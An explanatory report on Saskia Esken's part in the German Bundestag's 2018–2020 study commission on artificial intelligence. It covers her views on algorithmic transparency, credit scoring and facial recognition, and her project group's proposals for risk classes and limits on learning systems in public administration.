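# Saskia Esken in the Bundestag Study Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2018–2020

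## What was the commission, and what was Esken's place in it?

The Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz was a study commission of the Bundestag, the German federal parliament, that ran from September 2018 to October 2020. A study commission (Enquete-Kommission) is a temporary body in which members of parliament and outside experts examine a broad question and recommend action. In this one, 19 members of parliament and 19 experts examined what artificial intelligence (AI) might do for the economy and society, and what rules it would need. Saskia Esken, a member of parliament for the Social Democratic Party (SPD) with training in computing, sat in the project group on AI and the state, one of six groups each covering one field. In December 2019, she became co-leader of her party.

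A study commission advises only parliament, and it cannot make law or bind the government with its recommendations. Constanze Kurz, a computer scientist who had sat on an earlier study commission, stressed this in a panel discussion published in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019). The Digital Council and the Data Ethics Commission, which were also advising on AI at the time, belonged to the government. The parliamentary groups (the parties' blocs in the Bundestag) each nominate some of a study commission's experts, but the expert members are formally independent. Aljoscha Burchardt, a computational linguist who also took part in the panel discussion, was nominated by the liberal FDP but belonged to no party.

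A study commission produces a report, and members who disagree with the majority can add a dissenting opinion (Sondervotum). Others decide whether to act on the report's recommendations. In a set of questions to the government in 2020, the Greens wrote that a study commission has an effect only if the government takes up its recommendations, examines them and, where possible, acts on them soon. Their text opens the government's reply, *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*. An earlier study commission, on the internet and digital society, had finished five years before this one began. Mario Mieruch, a member of parliament without a party group, told the plenary that the earlier commission's experts still complained that almost none of their proposals had led to political decisions. That was only one politician's summary,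 but Petra Sitte of Die Linke (the Left party) voiced the same worry when she said she hoped the new commission's results would not vanish into drawers.

### From the motion to the vote

In May 2018 the parliamentary groups of the governing coalition, the SPD and the Christian Democrats of CDU/CSU, resolved to propose a commission on AI. In the resolution, published by the CSU-Landesgruppe (2018), the Bavarian CSU's members of the Bundestag, they described AI as a decisive factor in competition between companies and wanted Germany to take the lead in innovation. CDU/CSU, SPD, FDP and Die Linke sponsored the motion that followed, printed paper 19/2978. Its title referred to "societal responsibility" and to economic, social and ecological potential. Anna Christmann of the Greens credited talks between the parliamentary groups for the breadth of the mandate, and her group voted for the motion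 although it had not signed it.

After a debate scheduled for an hour, the plenary adopted the motion on 28 June 2018 with the votes of all parliamentary groups, according to the Bundestag's stenographic record, *Plenarprotokoll 19/42* (2018). The commission's own English summary gives the founding date as 26 June, which was probably taken from the motion itself. The paper with the next number, the Bundestag's *Einsetzung einer Enquete-Kommission „Berufliche Bildung in der digitalen Arbeitswelt“* (2018), which proposed a parallel commission on vocational training, bears that date.

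Nobody voted against the commission, though several speakers doubted its timing. Sören Bartol, a deputy chair of the SPD group, opened the debate by acknowledging that France already had its own AI centre and that the German government would present the outline of its strategy within three weeks, but he argued that such a far-reaching technology called for a debate across the whole of society. Martin Hebner of the right-wing AfD kept interrupting to say that companies had long since moved ahead, and called the commission occupational therapy. Christmann feared it would be a fig leaf for government delay. Tankred Schipanski of the CDU/CSU replied that the government would continue its AI projects in parallel, and that the results of its autumn strategy could feed into the commission's work. Daniela Kolbe, who would become the commission's chair, said she liked study commissions because they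 worked from evidence and towards consensus across party lines, which she often found lacking in current politics.

The only contested vote was on a Green amendment (printed paper 19/3016) to open all sittings to the public. Die Linke, the AfD and one FDP member supported it, but CDU/CSU and SPD voted it down, according to *Wenn Maschinen denken*, the front-page report in the Bundestag's weekly newspaper *Das Parlament* on 2 July 2018. Christmann argued that people would accept AI only if they trusted it, and that closed sittings would not help. Her colleague Dieter Janecek pointed to France, where more than 200 local events had accompanied the national AI strategy. Burchardt later argued for closed sittings, saying that politicians sometimes need to admit what they do not know and that a scientist should be able to speak without his employer watching on television. Both arguments have some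 force. Because the amendment failed, much of the work took place out of public view, which makes an individual member's contribution harder to trace.

### Members and working method

The commission first met on 27 September 2018, with the Bundestag's president, Wolfgang Schäuble, present, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein* (2018), published that day. Parliament's television channel broadcast the meeting. According to Burchardt, not much happened beyond 38 people introducing themselves. He said the expected routine was for one spokesperson from each party to meet and set the rough direction before the full commission convened. A retreat in mid-October was to settle which smaller groups to form. The commission had not yet decided whether to divide the work by government department, technology or area of use.

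The commission chose to organize its project groups by area of use, with three in a first phase (the economy, the state, health) and three in a second (work, education and research; mobility; media). Full sittings were held on Monday afternoons, lasted about three hours and were partly public. On 1 April 2019, for instance, members heard the project groups' reports and the chair's report from the spokespersons' meeting in closed session, according to the Bundestag's agenda (2019).

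Invited talks, by contrast, were open to the public. Carla Hustedt of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation, was scheduled to speak on responsibility and transparency on 6 May (Bundestag, 2019), and Judith Simon of the University of Hamburg on justice and non-discrimination on 3 June (Bundestag, 2019). In November, after the first-phase groups had finished, the Data Ethics Commission presented its results, also in public (Bundestag, 2019). On 10 February 2020 the subjects were bias, a model of risk classes and the control of algorithms, and the first speaker on the agenda was Katharina Zweig, herself a member of the study commission (Bundestag, 2020).

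The mood was not always as collegial as Kolbe had hoped. On 19 December 2019, the SPD parliamentary group issued a statement on the half-time results in which the SPD delegation complained that some members had misunderstood the commission's task. The delegation added that the subject was too important for political games and leaks.

The SPD expected from the start that the final report would come after the summer of 2020, and the commission roughly kept to that plan. It released short versions of the second-phase groups' results on 25 September and held a public event three days later. Kolbe handed the final report to Schäuble on 28 October, as a photograph in the Bundestag's picture archive (2020) shows. The report is about 800 pages long, and Schröder and Röspel, both from the SPD, found it so hard to get an overview of that they put together a shorter reader for trade unionists.

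Lothar Schröder was an expert member and, until September 2019, sat on the national board of the services union ver.di. René Röspel, a member of parliament, was the SPD's spokesman in the commission. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *SPD stellt Sachverständige für Enquete Kommission "Künstliche Intelligenz" vor* (2018) names the party's other experts: Sami Haddadin, a robotics researcher at the Technical University of Munich; Lena-Sophie Müller of D21, a network for the digital society; and Jan Kuhlen, a lawyer from D64, a centre for digital progress. The table shows where the SPD placed its people in the two phases, based on the Bundestag's roster of 12 June 2020, *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020).

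| SPD member | Role | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniela Kolbe | Member of parliament, chair of the commission | Health | Work, education, research (deputy) |
| René Röspel | Member of parliament, spokesman | Health; economy (deputy) | Work, education, research (chair) |
| Saskia Esken | Member of parliament | State | None |
| Arno Klare | Member of parliament | Economy | Mobility |
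| Falko Mohrs | Member of parliament | Economy | Mobility; media (deputy) |
| Klaus Mindrup | Member of parliament | None | Mobility |
| Elvan Korkmaz-Emre | Member of parliament | None | Media |
| Siemtje Möller | Member of parliament | State (deputy) | None |
| Jens Zimmermann | Member of parliament | Health (deputy) | None |
| Sami Haddadin | Expert member | Health | Work, education, research |
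| Lothar Schröder | Expert member | Economy | Work, education, research |
| Lena-Sophie Müller | Expert member | State | Media |
| Jan Kuhlen | Expert member | State | Media |

### Esken's seat in project group 2

Esken left her studies in literature and sociology unfinished, earned a professional certificate in IT in 1991 and worked in computing until 1994, according to the short biography in EPFL's *Saskia Esken*. She entered the Bundestag in 2013 and specialised in digital policy. When the commission began, she sat on the interior committee and the Digital Agenda committee, which had the lead in following the commission's work. The Digital Agenda committee had already held a public hearing on AI and robotics on 22 March 2017, and the minutes, the Bundestag's *Protokoll der 85. Sitzung* (2017), list her among the committee's full members.

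In keeping with that background, Esken sat in project group 2, "AI and the state", which covered public administration, security and infrastructure. Anke Domscheit-Berg of Die Linke chaired the group, which met from February to September 2019. The SPD had three of its thirteen full seats. Esken held one and the expert members Kuhlen and Müller held the others, so she was the only SPD politician in the group apart from Möller, a deputy member. This gave her a strong position within the SPD delegation but no control over what the group wrote, since three votes fell well short of a majority.

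According to the encyclopedia article *Saskia Esken*, Esken became co-leader of the SPD with Norbert Walter-Borjans on 6 December 2019. The roster of the following June lists her in none of the three second-phase groups and gives no reason for her absence. Leading a governing party may have left her too little time for the commission, but it is about as plausible that the parties simply matched people to topics. Three other full members from the first phase are also missing from the second: Christoph Bernstiel and Tino Sorge of the CDU/CSU and Götz Frömming of the AfD. All four were members of parliament, and new colleagues such as Mindrup and Korkmaz-Emre joined for the new subjects. "AI and the state" had also finished its meetings more than two months before the SPD changed its leaders. Esken may still have been a member of the commission without a seat in a project group.

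### What survives of her own voice

Esken did not speak in the founding debate, where Bartol, Kolbe and Röspel spoke for the SPD. Her views from that week appear in an interview on the second page of the same issue of Das Parlament, published almost three months before the commission first met. Only the first of the twelve questions is about the commission. She answered that she hoped to understand much more precisely what AI would involve and where research needed support, and above all to shape the social and legal framework so that the technology brought improvements and no new loss of freedom. Much of the rest of the interview is about schools and retraining. Near the end, asked where AI decisions would make her uneasy, she spoke of what it would take to reassure her and "people who do not sit in study commissions", which suggests she already expected a seat.

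The interview and a chapter on algorithms that she published in 2018 are good evidence of what she brought to the commission, but the interview cannot show what she did there.

Röspel spoke publicly for the delegation over the next two years. He gave the SPD's statements on the first meeting and on the half-time results. He gave another in September 2020, in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Arbeit mit KI und trotz KI* (2020), and one on the day of the final report, in its *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020). The Bundestag's programme for the public event of 28 September 2020, *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz jetzt Zukunft gemeinsam gestalten!* (2020), lists him as summing up for the SPD. Esken's absence from these texts is weak evidence of how active she was, because speaking for the delegation was Röspel's job and a member could be busy in a project group without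 signing a press release.

The easily available records of the commission's sittings are agendas rather than minutes, so they show who gave talks but not which members asked which questions. Esken may have argued hard in closed session, or she may have left the drafting to Kuhlen and Müller. The press statements also don't establish who spoke for the SPD when the plenary debated the final report. This report therefore attributes the project group's text to the group and SPD statements to the delegation, unless separate evidence shows that an idea was Esken's.

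## What did Esken and the SPD group want?

Esken set out her views on algorithms most fully in a book chapter that she wrote in early 2018, a few months before the commission existed, so it was not part of the commission's work. The chapter cites the coalition agreement of 7 February and describes the EU's new data protection rules, due in May, as still to come.

### Rankings, insurance and credit scores

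In *Algorithmen*, Esken began with search engines and social networks, which most of her readers used every day and which sort the flow of news. She repeated the half-ironic saying that whatever misses Google's first page of results might as well not exist. Facebook had just announced that it would rank posts by friends above those of official pages. Esken thought the debate about whether this was sensible missed the main problem, which was that nobody outside the company knew the criteria and weights behind the ranking.

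She then turned to health insurance, where some German insurers were trying out discounts for customers who handed over health data. Esken granted that such data could be valuable to researchers and to a patient's own doctor, but she expected insurers' discounts for a few to become pressure on everyone. People with an existing illness would have to choose between paying more and revealing information that might raise their premium, restrict their cover or rule it out. That would end the solidarity principle, under which Germany's statutory health insurance charges people by income and not by risk. Her argument rests on a forecast, but it is plausible because the more healthy people disclose their data, the more suspicious insurers will be of those who don't.

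Her third example was Schufa, Germany's best-known credit bureau. Its scores affect whether people get loans or contracts, and on what terms. Esken acknowledged that credit bureaus had done useful work for decades, but she called them a prime example of opacity. The public, she said, knew nothing about Schufa's algorithm and far too little about the source and quality of its data.

Algorithms can also affect whole groups. The German Foreign Office was working on a system to detect crises early, using data from sensors, cameras, weather stations, mobile phone networks, social media and people on the spot. Others were trying to predict epidemics and crime in similar ways. Esken saw benefits in these systems, but also a risk of unequal treatment and discrimination. She concluded that politicians had to act but should look at each sector separately.

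### How much transparency, and for whom?

Esken's firmest demand concerned the state. She argued that when it uses algorithms to help make decisions, citizens and oversight bodies may demand "maximum transparency", because political decisions under the rule of law have to be open to view. She did not discuss cases in which openness might help people evade the law, for instance by showing them how a tax office picks returns for closer inspection. Schufa used a similar argument to keep its own algorithm secret, saying that people could manipulate their scores if they knew how it worked.

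She was much less certain about companies. They regard their algorithms as trade secrets, and she noted that the courts had agreed. She asked, but did not answer, whether consumers need a legal right to see the source code and whether it would do them any good. She also left open whether a public authority should inspect algorithms or whether a civil society organisation could do so on the state's behalf.

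She did point to one attempt to get around the secrecy, the OpenSchufa project. The campaign groups AlgorithmWatch and Open Knowledge Foundation were collecting the reports that people can request about their own Schufa data. Working with journalists from *Der Spiegel* and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk, they hoped to reconstruct the algorithm's behaviour from many such reports. Esken wrote that politicians would do well to take the results seriously. Until then, only the federal and state data protection commissioners had access to the algorithm.

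Source code would reveal only part of what matters. Esken argued that the quality of a decision depends less on the programming than on the data and how someone has structured them, so any system of control has to cover all three. Someone has chosen what to record, in which categories and from which sources, and a learning system picks up any slant in those choices. People tend to treat data as neutral, even though they expect a human's experience to be subjective. She therefore wanted a duty of transparency to include disclosure of the data sets and an independent check of them for bias. She also wanted the data to be current, complete or at least representative, properly classified and suited to the purpose. These requirements are the most demanding part of the chapter, and disclosure could conflict with data protection because the data sets may contain personal details. Esken did not say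 how she would reconcile the two.

It also mattered to Esken how a human is involved in a decision. An algorithm may make the final decision alone, make decisions that a person checks, or only support a person who decides. She did not assume that humans were the safer decision-makers, and asked how reliable and transparent their criteria are and how objective their experience is. If an algorithm discriminates, either someone programmed it that way or it learned from data that reflect existing discrimination.

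Esken accepted that even the greatest possible transparency might not prevent harm to society, and that lawmakers therefore also had to consider where algorithms may be used and what effects they may have. For example, a health insurer could publish its full pricing formula and still undermine the solidarity principle. She argued that existing law already binds algorithms, since human dignity, the ban on discrimination and the solidarity principle apply whether a person or a program decides, but she did not name any use that she would prohibit.

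### The gap in Article 22

Esken stressed that the protections in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, apply only to fully automated decisions. The article gives people the right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal consequences for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. They can state their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

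Suppose, for example, that a bank's website automatically rejects loan applications from customers whose Schufa credit score is below a threshold. The decision is fully automated, so Article 22 applies. If an employee instead looks at the same score, follows it and signs the rejection, the customer is no better off. But on Esken's reading, the algorithm has only prepared a decision that a human then took, so Article 22 does not protect the customer.

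She added that the GDPR requires no transparency or control of algorithms, only an announcement that they are in use. This is an overstatement, because the regulation also obliges companies to give meaningful information about the logic involved in decisions under Article 22. But she read Article 22 as not covering scoring, and on that reading this duty would not have helped the bank's customer either.

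The EU Court of Justice has since closed much of the gap. In its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023, it ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a bank or other recipient draws strongly on the score. The court reasoned that people would otherwise lack protection whenever a company treated scoring as mere preparation, which Esken had worried about almost six years earlier. Article 22 still does not cover the scoring if the bank gives the score little weight.

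Esken thought the GDPR dealt better with data, since it requires companies, with some exceptions, to tell people when they collect and process their personal data. She also hoped that the ePrivacy Regulation, which the EU was then negotiating, would cover metadata, such as a phone's location. It might, for instance, allow messaging services such as WhatsApp to process metadata only with the user's consent.

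### An inspectorate and a commission

Esken turned to the SPD's 2017 election manifesto for a way to control algorithms. In it, the party had proposed an "Algorithmen-TÜV". The TÜV are the technical inspection associations best known in Germany for regularly testing whether cars are roadworthy. The party wanted a similar inspection for software to ensure that software-based decisions don't discriminate against or harm anyone.

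The Algorithmen-TÜV was a milder proposal than its name suggests. As Esken described it, supervisory authorities could check whether an insurer's algorithms discriminate or an AI system draws false conclusions if they had reasonable suspicion. A car must pass inspection whether or not anyone suspects a fault. Under Esken's proposal, someone would first have to notice a problem, which is hard when, as she complained, the people affected cannot see how the system works. The Algorithmen-TÜV would therefore have been of little use without her transparency rules.

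The coalition agreement did not go as far. Esken found in it a commitment to non-discrimination and transparency in the digital world and a plan for the Data Ethics Commission. She added that "we" would also welcome a Bundestag study commission on the ethics of algorithms and data. She therefore wanted a commission early on, though the idea may not have been hers. The Bundestag set one up within months, but with a brief that went well beyond ethics.

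### Facial recognition at railway stations

On 4 January 2020, during the commission's second year and a month after she became co-leader of the SPD, Esken expressed concern on Twitter about false positives in automatic facial recognition, where the system mistakes an innocent passer-by for someone on a watch list. Interior Minister Horst Seehofer wanted to introduce the technology at 134 railway stations and 14 airports, following a trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station. The trade news site Biometric Update summarised Esken's post in a single sentence of *Face biometrics deployed for train station security in Asia*, so her exact argument is uncertain.

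The worry is serious even when the error rate sounds tiny. *Privacy, bias and safety* (Meyer, 2020) reported that London's Metropolitan Police put its false positive rate at 0.1 per cent, while an independent evaluation found the same system wrong 81 per cent of the time. Both figures can be true if the first refers to all the faces scanned and the second only to the alarms. If 100,000 people pass the cameras, an error rate of 0.1 per cent produces about 100 false alarms. If the cameras also correctly identify 23 people on the list, about 81 per cent of the alarms are false.

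Later in January, the government dropped facial recognition powers from its police reform. The interior ministry told Meyer that it still considered the technology very useful but wanted a public debate before parliament passed the law. Days earlier, Ulrich Kelber, the federal data protection commissioner and a former SPD member of parliament, had said that there was no legal basis for facial recognition in public spaces. He feared that people who could not move about unobserved might stay away from demonstrations. Unlike complaints about false positives, that objection would apply even to a system that made no mistakes.

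DW's *German controversy over video surveillance* noted that some Social Democrats in the coalition were sceptical of Seehofer's plans, so Esken was not alone in her party. Meyer's account does not connect her post with the government's retreat.

The SPD later accepted live facial recognition. In July 2026 the Bundestag passed a new Federal Police Act that allows its use, according to Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police*, though the investigative outlet Correctiv disputed that enough members were present for the vote. In *Das Bundespolizeigesetz bekommt einen lange überfälligen Modernisierungsschub* (2026), the SPD's parliamentary group welcomed the act as long overdue.

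### The SPD group: social progress and work

The SPD's three speakers in the founding debate of June 2018 were mainly concerned with who would benefit from AI. Bartol spoke of an old human dream of a life without toil, in which machines do the unpleasant work and people have more time for family, education and culture. Following the physicist Stephen Hawking, he said this depended on society sharing the wealth the machines produce, which would require good education and industrial policy as well as intelligent tax law. He wanted Europe to lead in AI, but within limits, which he compared to the traffic rules every driver has to obey.

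In his press statement of the same day, *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen* (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, 2018), Bartol went further on control. He called for democratic control of algorithmic decisions, a legal framework, and oversight to prevent abuse and discrimination. This comes close to the Algorithmen-TÜV, although he did not use the term.

Kolbe gave the group its guiding idea when she said the SPD wanted to turn technical progress into progress for society. According to the Bundestag's record, she also talked at some length about discrimination, using the example of software in Pennsylvania that helps judges decide on early release by estimating how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. She said skin colour weighs heavily in the software's estimates. She thought well-regulated algorithms could reduce discrimination instead of perpetuating it. She then asked how much autonomy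 weapons should have, and whether people in need of care have a right to the touch of another person.

Röspel's speech was the most searching of the three. After saying that "we" can now enable machines to decide intelligently, he corrected himself, saying that only some people can and that parliament should ask who they are. He wanted the way machines reach decisions to be transparent. He expected automation, such as self-driving vehicles, to create losers as well as winners, and he wondered whether a social market economy could distribute the gains fairly or whether society would need a new social contract oriented to the common good. He doubted that the commission would get to this question in two years. Röspel also cited Hawking's fear that AI might be the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Hansjörg Durz of the CDU/CSU quoted the full sentence, in which Hawking said that it could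 be the best or the worst.

As the delegation's spokesman, Röspel later made more modest demands. At the first meeting in September 2018, he said that technology should serve people, not the other way round. When Andreas Wille interviewed him in *»Big Data«, gleich Kontrolle und Profit?* (2019), Röspel cited a World Economic Forum estimate that AI would eliminate 75 million jobs and create 133 million. He called it naive to think anyone could stop this. He said companies should introduce AI in a transparent and traceable way, involve their employees, train them and protect their data.

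In December 2019, Röspel cited German government figures of 1.8 million jobs lost and 2.3 million gained in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Der Mehrwert von KI muss sozial sein* (2019). These totals do not show whether a warehouse worker could get one of the new jobs. Röspel's answer was co-determination, transparency and training, which he called for again in September 2020. Co-determination (Mitbestimmung) is the legal right of German employees to a say in company decisions, mostly through elected works councils.

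By September 2020, he was calling the effects of AI on work the SPD group's central theme in the commission. He said in the SPD parliamentary group's statement that work was in the party's DNA and that the SPD's task had been to make sure employees' interests were not trampled. He expected AI to take over dangerous, heavy and repetitive tasks. He also listed areas where employers would need rules, including personnel administration, the selection of job applicants and the monitoring of work.

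On the day of the final report, the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion named four recommendations it had secured. Two were for more research, one on the labour market and one on how people and machines work together in companies. The others were for a public debate on the future of social security and for stronger co-determination. Only stronger co-determination would directly change the balance of power in a workplace. Of the four, only the debate on social security might cover the larger question Röspel had raised in 2018, whether the market economy can share out the gains from AI.

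### Citizens and employees

Esken and the delegation agreed on much, including the need for algorithms that do not discriminate and for outside control of companies that use them. Röspel's 2019 interview covered many of the topics in Esken's chapter, including automated decisions on loans and insurance, the ranking of news and the surveillance of public spaces. Esken also shared the group's concern with distribution. She wrote that the benefits of the digital transformation belonged to society as a whole and not to a few individuals, and she gave fair participation as much weight as civil and consumer rights.

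Esken and Röspel had different people in mind. Esken's chapter mentions citizens, patients, borrowers and users but does not discuss employment. The omission was partly due to her topic, since she talked about retraining in her interview with *Das Parlament* a few months later. The people in Röspel's press statements are mostly employees. Both asked for transparency, but Esken wanted it above all from the state and Röspel from employers.

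Employees often have a works council that can question a new system before the company introduces it, so it made sense for Röspel to ask for more co-determination. A person with a bad credit score or a decision from a public authority has no such body, so Esken needed disclosure rules and an inspectorate. She left open how either would work for private companies.

The group's emphasis on work shaped even Röspel's comments on other subjects. His statement on the half-time results of December 2019 dealt with jobs, training and co-determination. It contained no demands about AI in public administration or policing, although the results included those of Esken's own project group.

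## What rules did Esken's project group propose for AI used by the state?

Project group 2, led by Anke Domscheit-Berg of Die Linke, published a summary of its preliminary results on 18 December 2019. The summary sets out the majority's position and does not attribute proposals to individuals, so it does not show which, if any, were Esken's.

### What an authority would have to do

The project group proposed a procedure for every state system based on machine learning, however harmless it looked. An authority that wanted to use such a system would first assess how much harm it could do and assign it to a risk class. There is a good case for being stricter with the state than with companies, because people can't switch tax offices the way they can switch banks.

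A sensible classification has to consider what a system is for, because the same technique can be harmless in one office and dangerous in another. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit (2026), the federal employment agency, lists among its main AI applications a tool that copies details from job advertisements into its placement software. Staff confirm or correct the tool's suggestions, so a mistake takes a minute or two to fix. A similar program that picked out benefit claimants for fraud checks could leave an innocent person without rent money.

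The authority's duties would depend on the system's risk class. For a riskier system, it would have to disclose more and be better able to trace why the system produced a given result. Esken had demanded "maximum transparency" from the state, but under the group's scheme a low-risk system might need only a short notice. She may have accepted this as a compromise or thought it an improvement.

The authority would also have to check regularly for discrimination. The Greens took up this proposal in their 2020 questions to the federal government. They wrote that state systems must not discriminate in use, which can include how the systems interact with human decision-makers. A test of the software alone can miss this kind of discrimination. If a program scores two groups of applicants equally well, but officials overrule low scores more often for applicants with German names, the authority discriminates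 even though the program would pass the test.

The group wanted authorities to involve citizens where a system might affect basic rights. Consultation is most useful before an authority buys the system, while it can still choose another or none. People affected by a decision would also get a legal right to object and have a human handle their case. This right would cost money, because an authority that automates to cut jobs would still have to keep officials who can decide a case without the software.

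Besides restraints on the state, the group proposed a fund for social innovation and more open data to promote AI for the public good. A fund could pay for systems that benefit many people but that no company expects to sell at a profit. Open data would help developers who have no large datasets of their own. According to the Greens' questions, the group wanted the state to provide anonymised data lawfully, in good quality and in a machine-readable format, if possible without licence fees.

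People can sometimes be identified from anonymised data. In its final report, extracts of which are reprinted in Schröder and Röspel (2020), the commission noted that trying to do this was not a criminal offence. It recommended examining whether to criminalise deliberate attempts. Such a law would deter some people, but it could not restore anonymity once it was lost.

### Why learning systems were to have no discretion

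The project group did not want learning systems to exercise the discretion or judgement that German administrative law leaves to authorities. Where an authority has discretion (Ermessen), it may choose whether to act or which of several measures to take. Where it has scope for judgement (Beurteilungsspielraum), it has to apply a vague legal standard, such as whether a candidate is suitable for a post, and courts allow it some leeway. If the conditions for a "bound" decision are met, by contrast, the authority has to reach a particular result.

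Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz) already set a similar limit. An authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor scope for judgement. The commission explained that wording such as "must" or "is to" usually identifies such decisions. Separate provisions govern automated decisions in tax and social law.

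The commission's argument for keeping learning systems out of the other cases began with Article 19 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which guarantees that people can challenge any act of the state in court. A court that reviews a discretionary decision examines how the authority reached it, rather than simply making the decision again. It checks, for instance, whether officials ignored an important fact or relied on one that should not have counted. To do this, the court has to know the considerations behind the decision.

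An older expert system can meet this requirement because it follows rules that someone wrote down. The commission found that neural networks and other learning systems could not yet meet it, and concluded that authorities could not use them for discretionary decisions as long as outsiders could not see how they reached their results. Modern language models do not solve this problem. They can write a fluent justification for almost any result, but the text may not contain the considerations that actually led to the decision, which the court needs.

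The "not yet" suggests that better explanations could one day remove the objection. But full automation would also require Parliament to change the law, because section 35a excludes discretionary decisions no matter how well a system's decisions can be explained.

Child benefit shows how the rule works. Suppose a mother claims it for her 20-year-old son, who is at university. Because he is under 25 and enrolled, the agency has to pay a fixed monthly sum if he meets the other conditions, and nobody has to consider whether the family deserves it. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit uses AI to recognise the study and training certificates that applicants submit, and describes this as partial automation or decision support. If the software misreads a certificate, the mother can point to the document and a court can see the mistake.

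Suppose an unemployed warehouse worker asks the same agency to pay for retraining as a train driver. The law usually lets the agency fund such courses but does not require it to. An official has to consider whether she needs the training, how likely she would be to find work afterwards and whether a cheaper course would do. A learning system trained on past cases might estimate her chance of finding a job at 30 per cent. If the agency refused on that basis, a court could not tell whether the number reflected her qualifications, her age or her postcode. Under the group's rule, the system would not be allowed to make this decision.

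The official could still look at the 30 per cent before deciding. The commission noted that no law yet governed AI that merely supports an official. It argued that the need for one depended on whether the AI itself burdened the person affected, for example by limiting the official's freedom to decide. The more consistently officials followed the system's recommendations, the stronger the case for a law would be, so the commission wanted to base the answer on a study of officials' behaviour. Esken had seen a similar gap in Article 22 of the GDPR.

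This test is sensible, but its results would be easy to misread. Officials might follow a system 95 times out of 100 either because they defer to it or because it is usually right. A better study would include some deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many the officials catch.

### Where the members disagreed

The group could not agree on whether the state should be allowed to use systems in the highest risk class. The case for a ban depends largely on how the class is defined. A ban follows almost automatically if the class contains only systems that would do unacceptable harm. But if it covers every system that could do serious harm, it might also include software that helps emergency services decide where to send an ambulance, and banning that could lead to deaths. Strict conditions would allow such uses, but they work only if the authority follows them and someone checks that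 it does.

The use of AI in policing was also disputed. The best-known German test case began on 1 August 2017, when the Federal Police started testing facial recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz station. In an answer the Bundestag printed that month, the government said the police would run three systems on live video from the railway's cameras for six months to find out how well the software could recognise people and report them to officers. The police later extended the test, which ended on 31 July 2018.

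About 300 volunteers who often passed through the station supplied photographs for a watch list, according to DW's *Facial recognition surveillance test extended*. They also carried transponders, so the police knew when they were there. In December 2017 Thomas de Maizière, then interior minister, said the systems had identified people on the list in more than 70 per cent of cases and that fewer than 1 per cent of identifications were false. DW put the share of false matches at 0.3 per cent and reported a dispute over what that figure meant. Like the London police's error rate, it is far less reassuring if it is a share of all passers-by rather than of alarms alone.

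The conditions were also easier than in real police work. DW reported that the police kept updating the volunteers' pictures with recordings from the station's own cameras, whereas a wanted person's photograph may be years old. The volunteers had no reason to hide their faces, although some wore winter hats and scarves. The Federal Police headquarters evaluated the trial, according to the government's answer in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Test zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin-Südkreuz* (2018), so the police were judging a tool they might want to use.

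The police published their final report in October 2018. Horst Seehofer, who had succeeded de Maizière, said the system had proved itself so well that broad use was now possible. The Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers, criticised the results, and Die Linke questioned the government about them in *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2018). The project group began meeting four months after the police report. The trial could help the group judge the technology's accuracy, but not whether the police should be able to identify everyone who walks through a station.

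All members wanted international condemnation (Ächtung) of autonomous weapons, but not all wanted negotiations aimed at a ban. The difference matters because a treaty would bind governments, which can condemn a weapon without giving anything up. Supporters of talks can argue that condemnation alone will not stop an arms race. Sceptics can reply that a ban would restrain only the countries that sign and obey it, and that inspectors would struggle to verify what a weapon's software does.

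Schröder later used a traffic-light table to compare the commission's results with the demands of his union, ver.di. He marked the demand for a ban on autonomous weapons green, meaning full agreement. This was his own assessment of the whole final report, and it does not fit well with the disagreement in the project group.

### From the interim results to the federal register

The Greens wanted the government to act before the final report came out. In 2020 they asked whether the government would classify state AI systems by risk, prevent discrimination, involve citizens and provide open data, as the project group had recommended. They also asked who would be responsible, what the deadlines would be and how much money would be provided.

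The federal government gave a single answer to all 25 questions on the recommendations. It said that it did not act on interim reports or assess them in public, since this would pre-empt the final report, the debate in parliament and the revision of its own AI strategy. It added that the revision would draw on all available reports and recommendations. This position was defensible on procedural grounds, but the government did not say whether any authority had begun to classify its systems.

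Five years after the final report, Lemke, Bünger and colleagues from Die Linke (2025) complained in *Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz im Geschäftsbereich der Bundesregierung* (printed paper 21/2310) that the government had not applied the study commission's recommendations on risk classes for the public sector, or similar ones from the Data Ethics Commission and the expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme. They pointed out that federal ministries and agencies were already using more than 200 AI applications, according to a government answer of 2024, and concluded that federal authorities were doing so without systematically weighing the risks.

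The government replied on 21 November 2025 that each authority was examining and classifying its own systems under the EU's AI Act (Deutscher Bundestag, *Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz im Geschäftsbereich der Bundesregierung*, 2025, printed paper 21/2892). Lemke and her colleagues had also asked about the risk models that the government had been planning since 2022, but it reported no results from that work. Federal authorities therefore began to sort their systems by risk, as the project group had wanted, but under European law.

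An authority that classifies its own AI system has an incentive to choose a low risk class, because strict duties take time and money. The Federal Network Agency has a service desk for questions about the AI Act, and the government is building an advisory centre for AI in the administration, with 2.4 million euros in the draft budget for 2026. Even with this help, the authority still decides the classification itself.

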